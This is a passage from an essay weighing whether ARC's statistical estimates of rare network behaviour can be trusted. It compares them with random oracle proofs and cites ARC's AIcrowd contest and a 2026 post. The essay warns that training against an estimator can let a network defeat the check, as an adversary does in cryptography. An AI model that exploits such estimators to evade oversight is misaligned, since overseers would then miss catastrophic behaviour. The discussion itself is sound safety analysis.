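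A sceptic can reply that random oracle proofs succeeded under unusually good conditions. Experts designed hash functions to have no usable structure, other experts attacked them for decades, and users usually had years to replace the ones that failed. Trained networks are full of structure, few people have tested independence assumptions on them, and the first sign that an estimate is missing an argument may be a catastrophe, when it is too late for a revision to help. The worst failures in cryptography happened when an adversary could choose a program after learning how others would check it. Training against an estimator creates a similar situation, even if nobody intends harm.

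I think the sceptic has the better case for relying on these estimates today, because the successes so far are mostly for random weights.

ARC's newest public project, a contest with the company AIcrowd, is also about random networks, so it won't settle the question. An estimator that turned the structure of a trained network into advice and then predicted the network's rare behaviour would be evidence for the optimist. The 2026 post says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".
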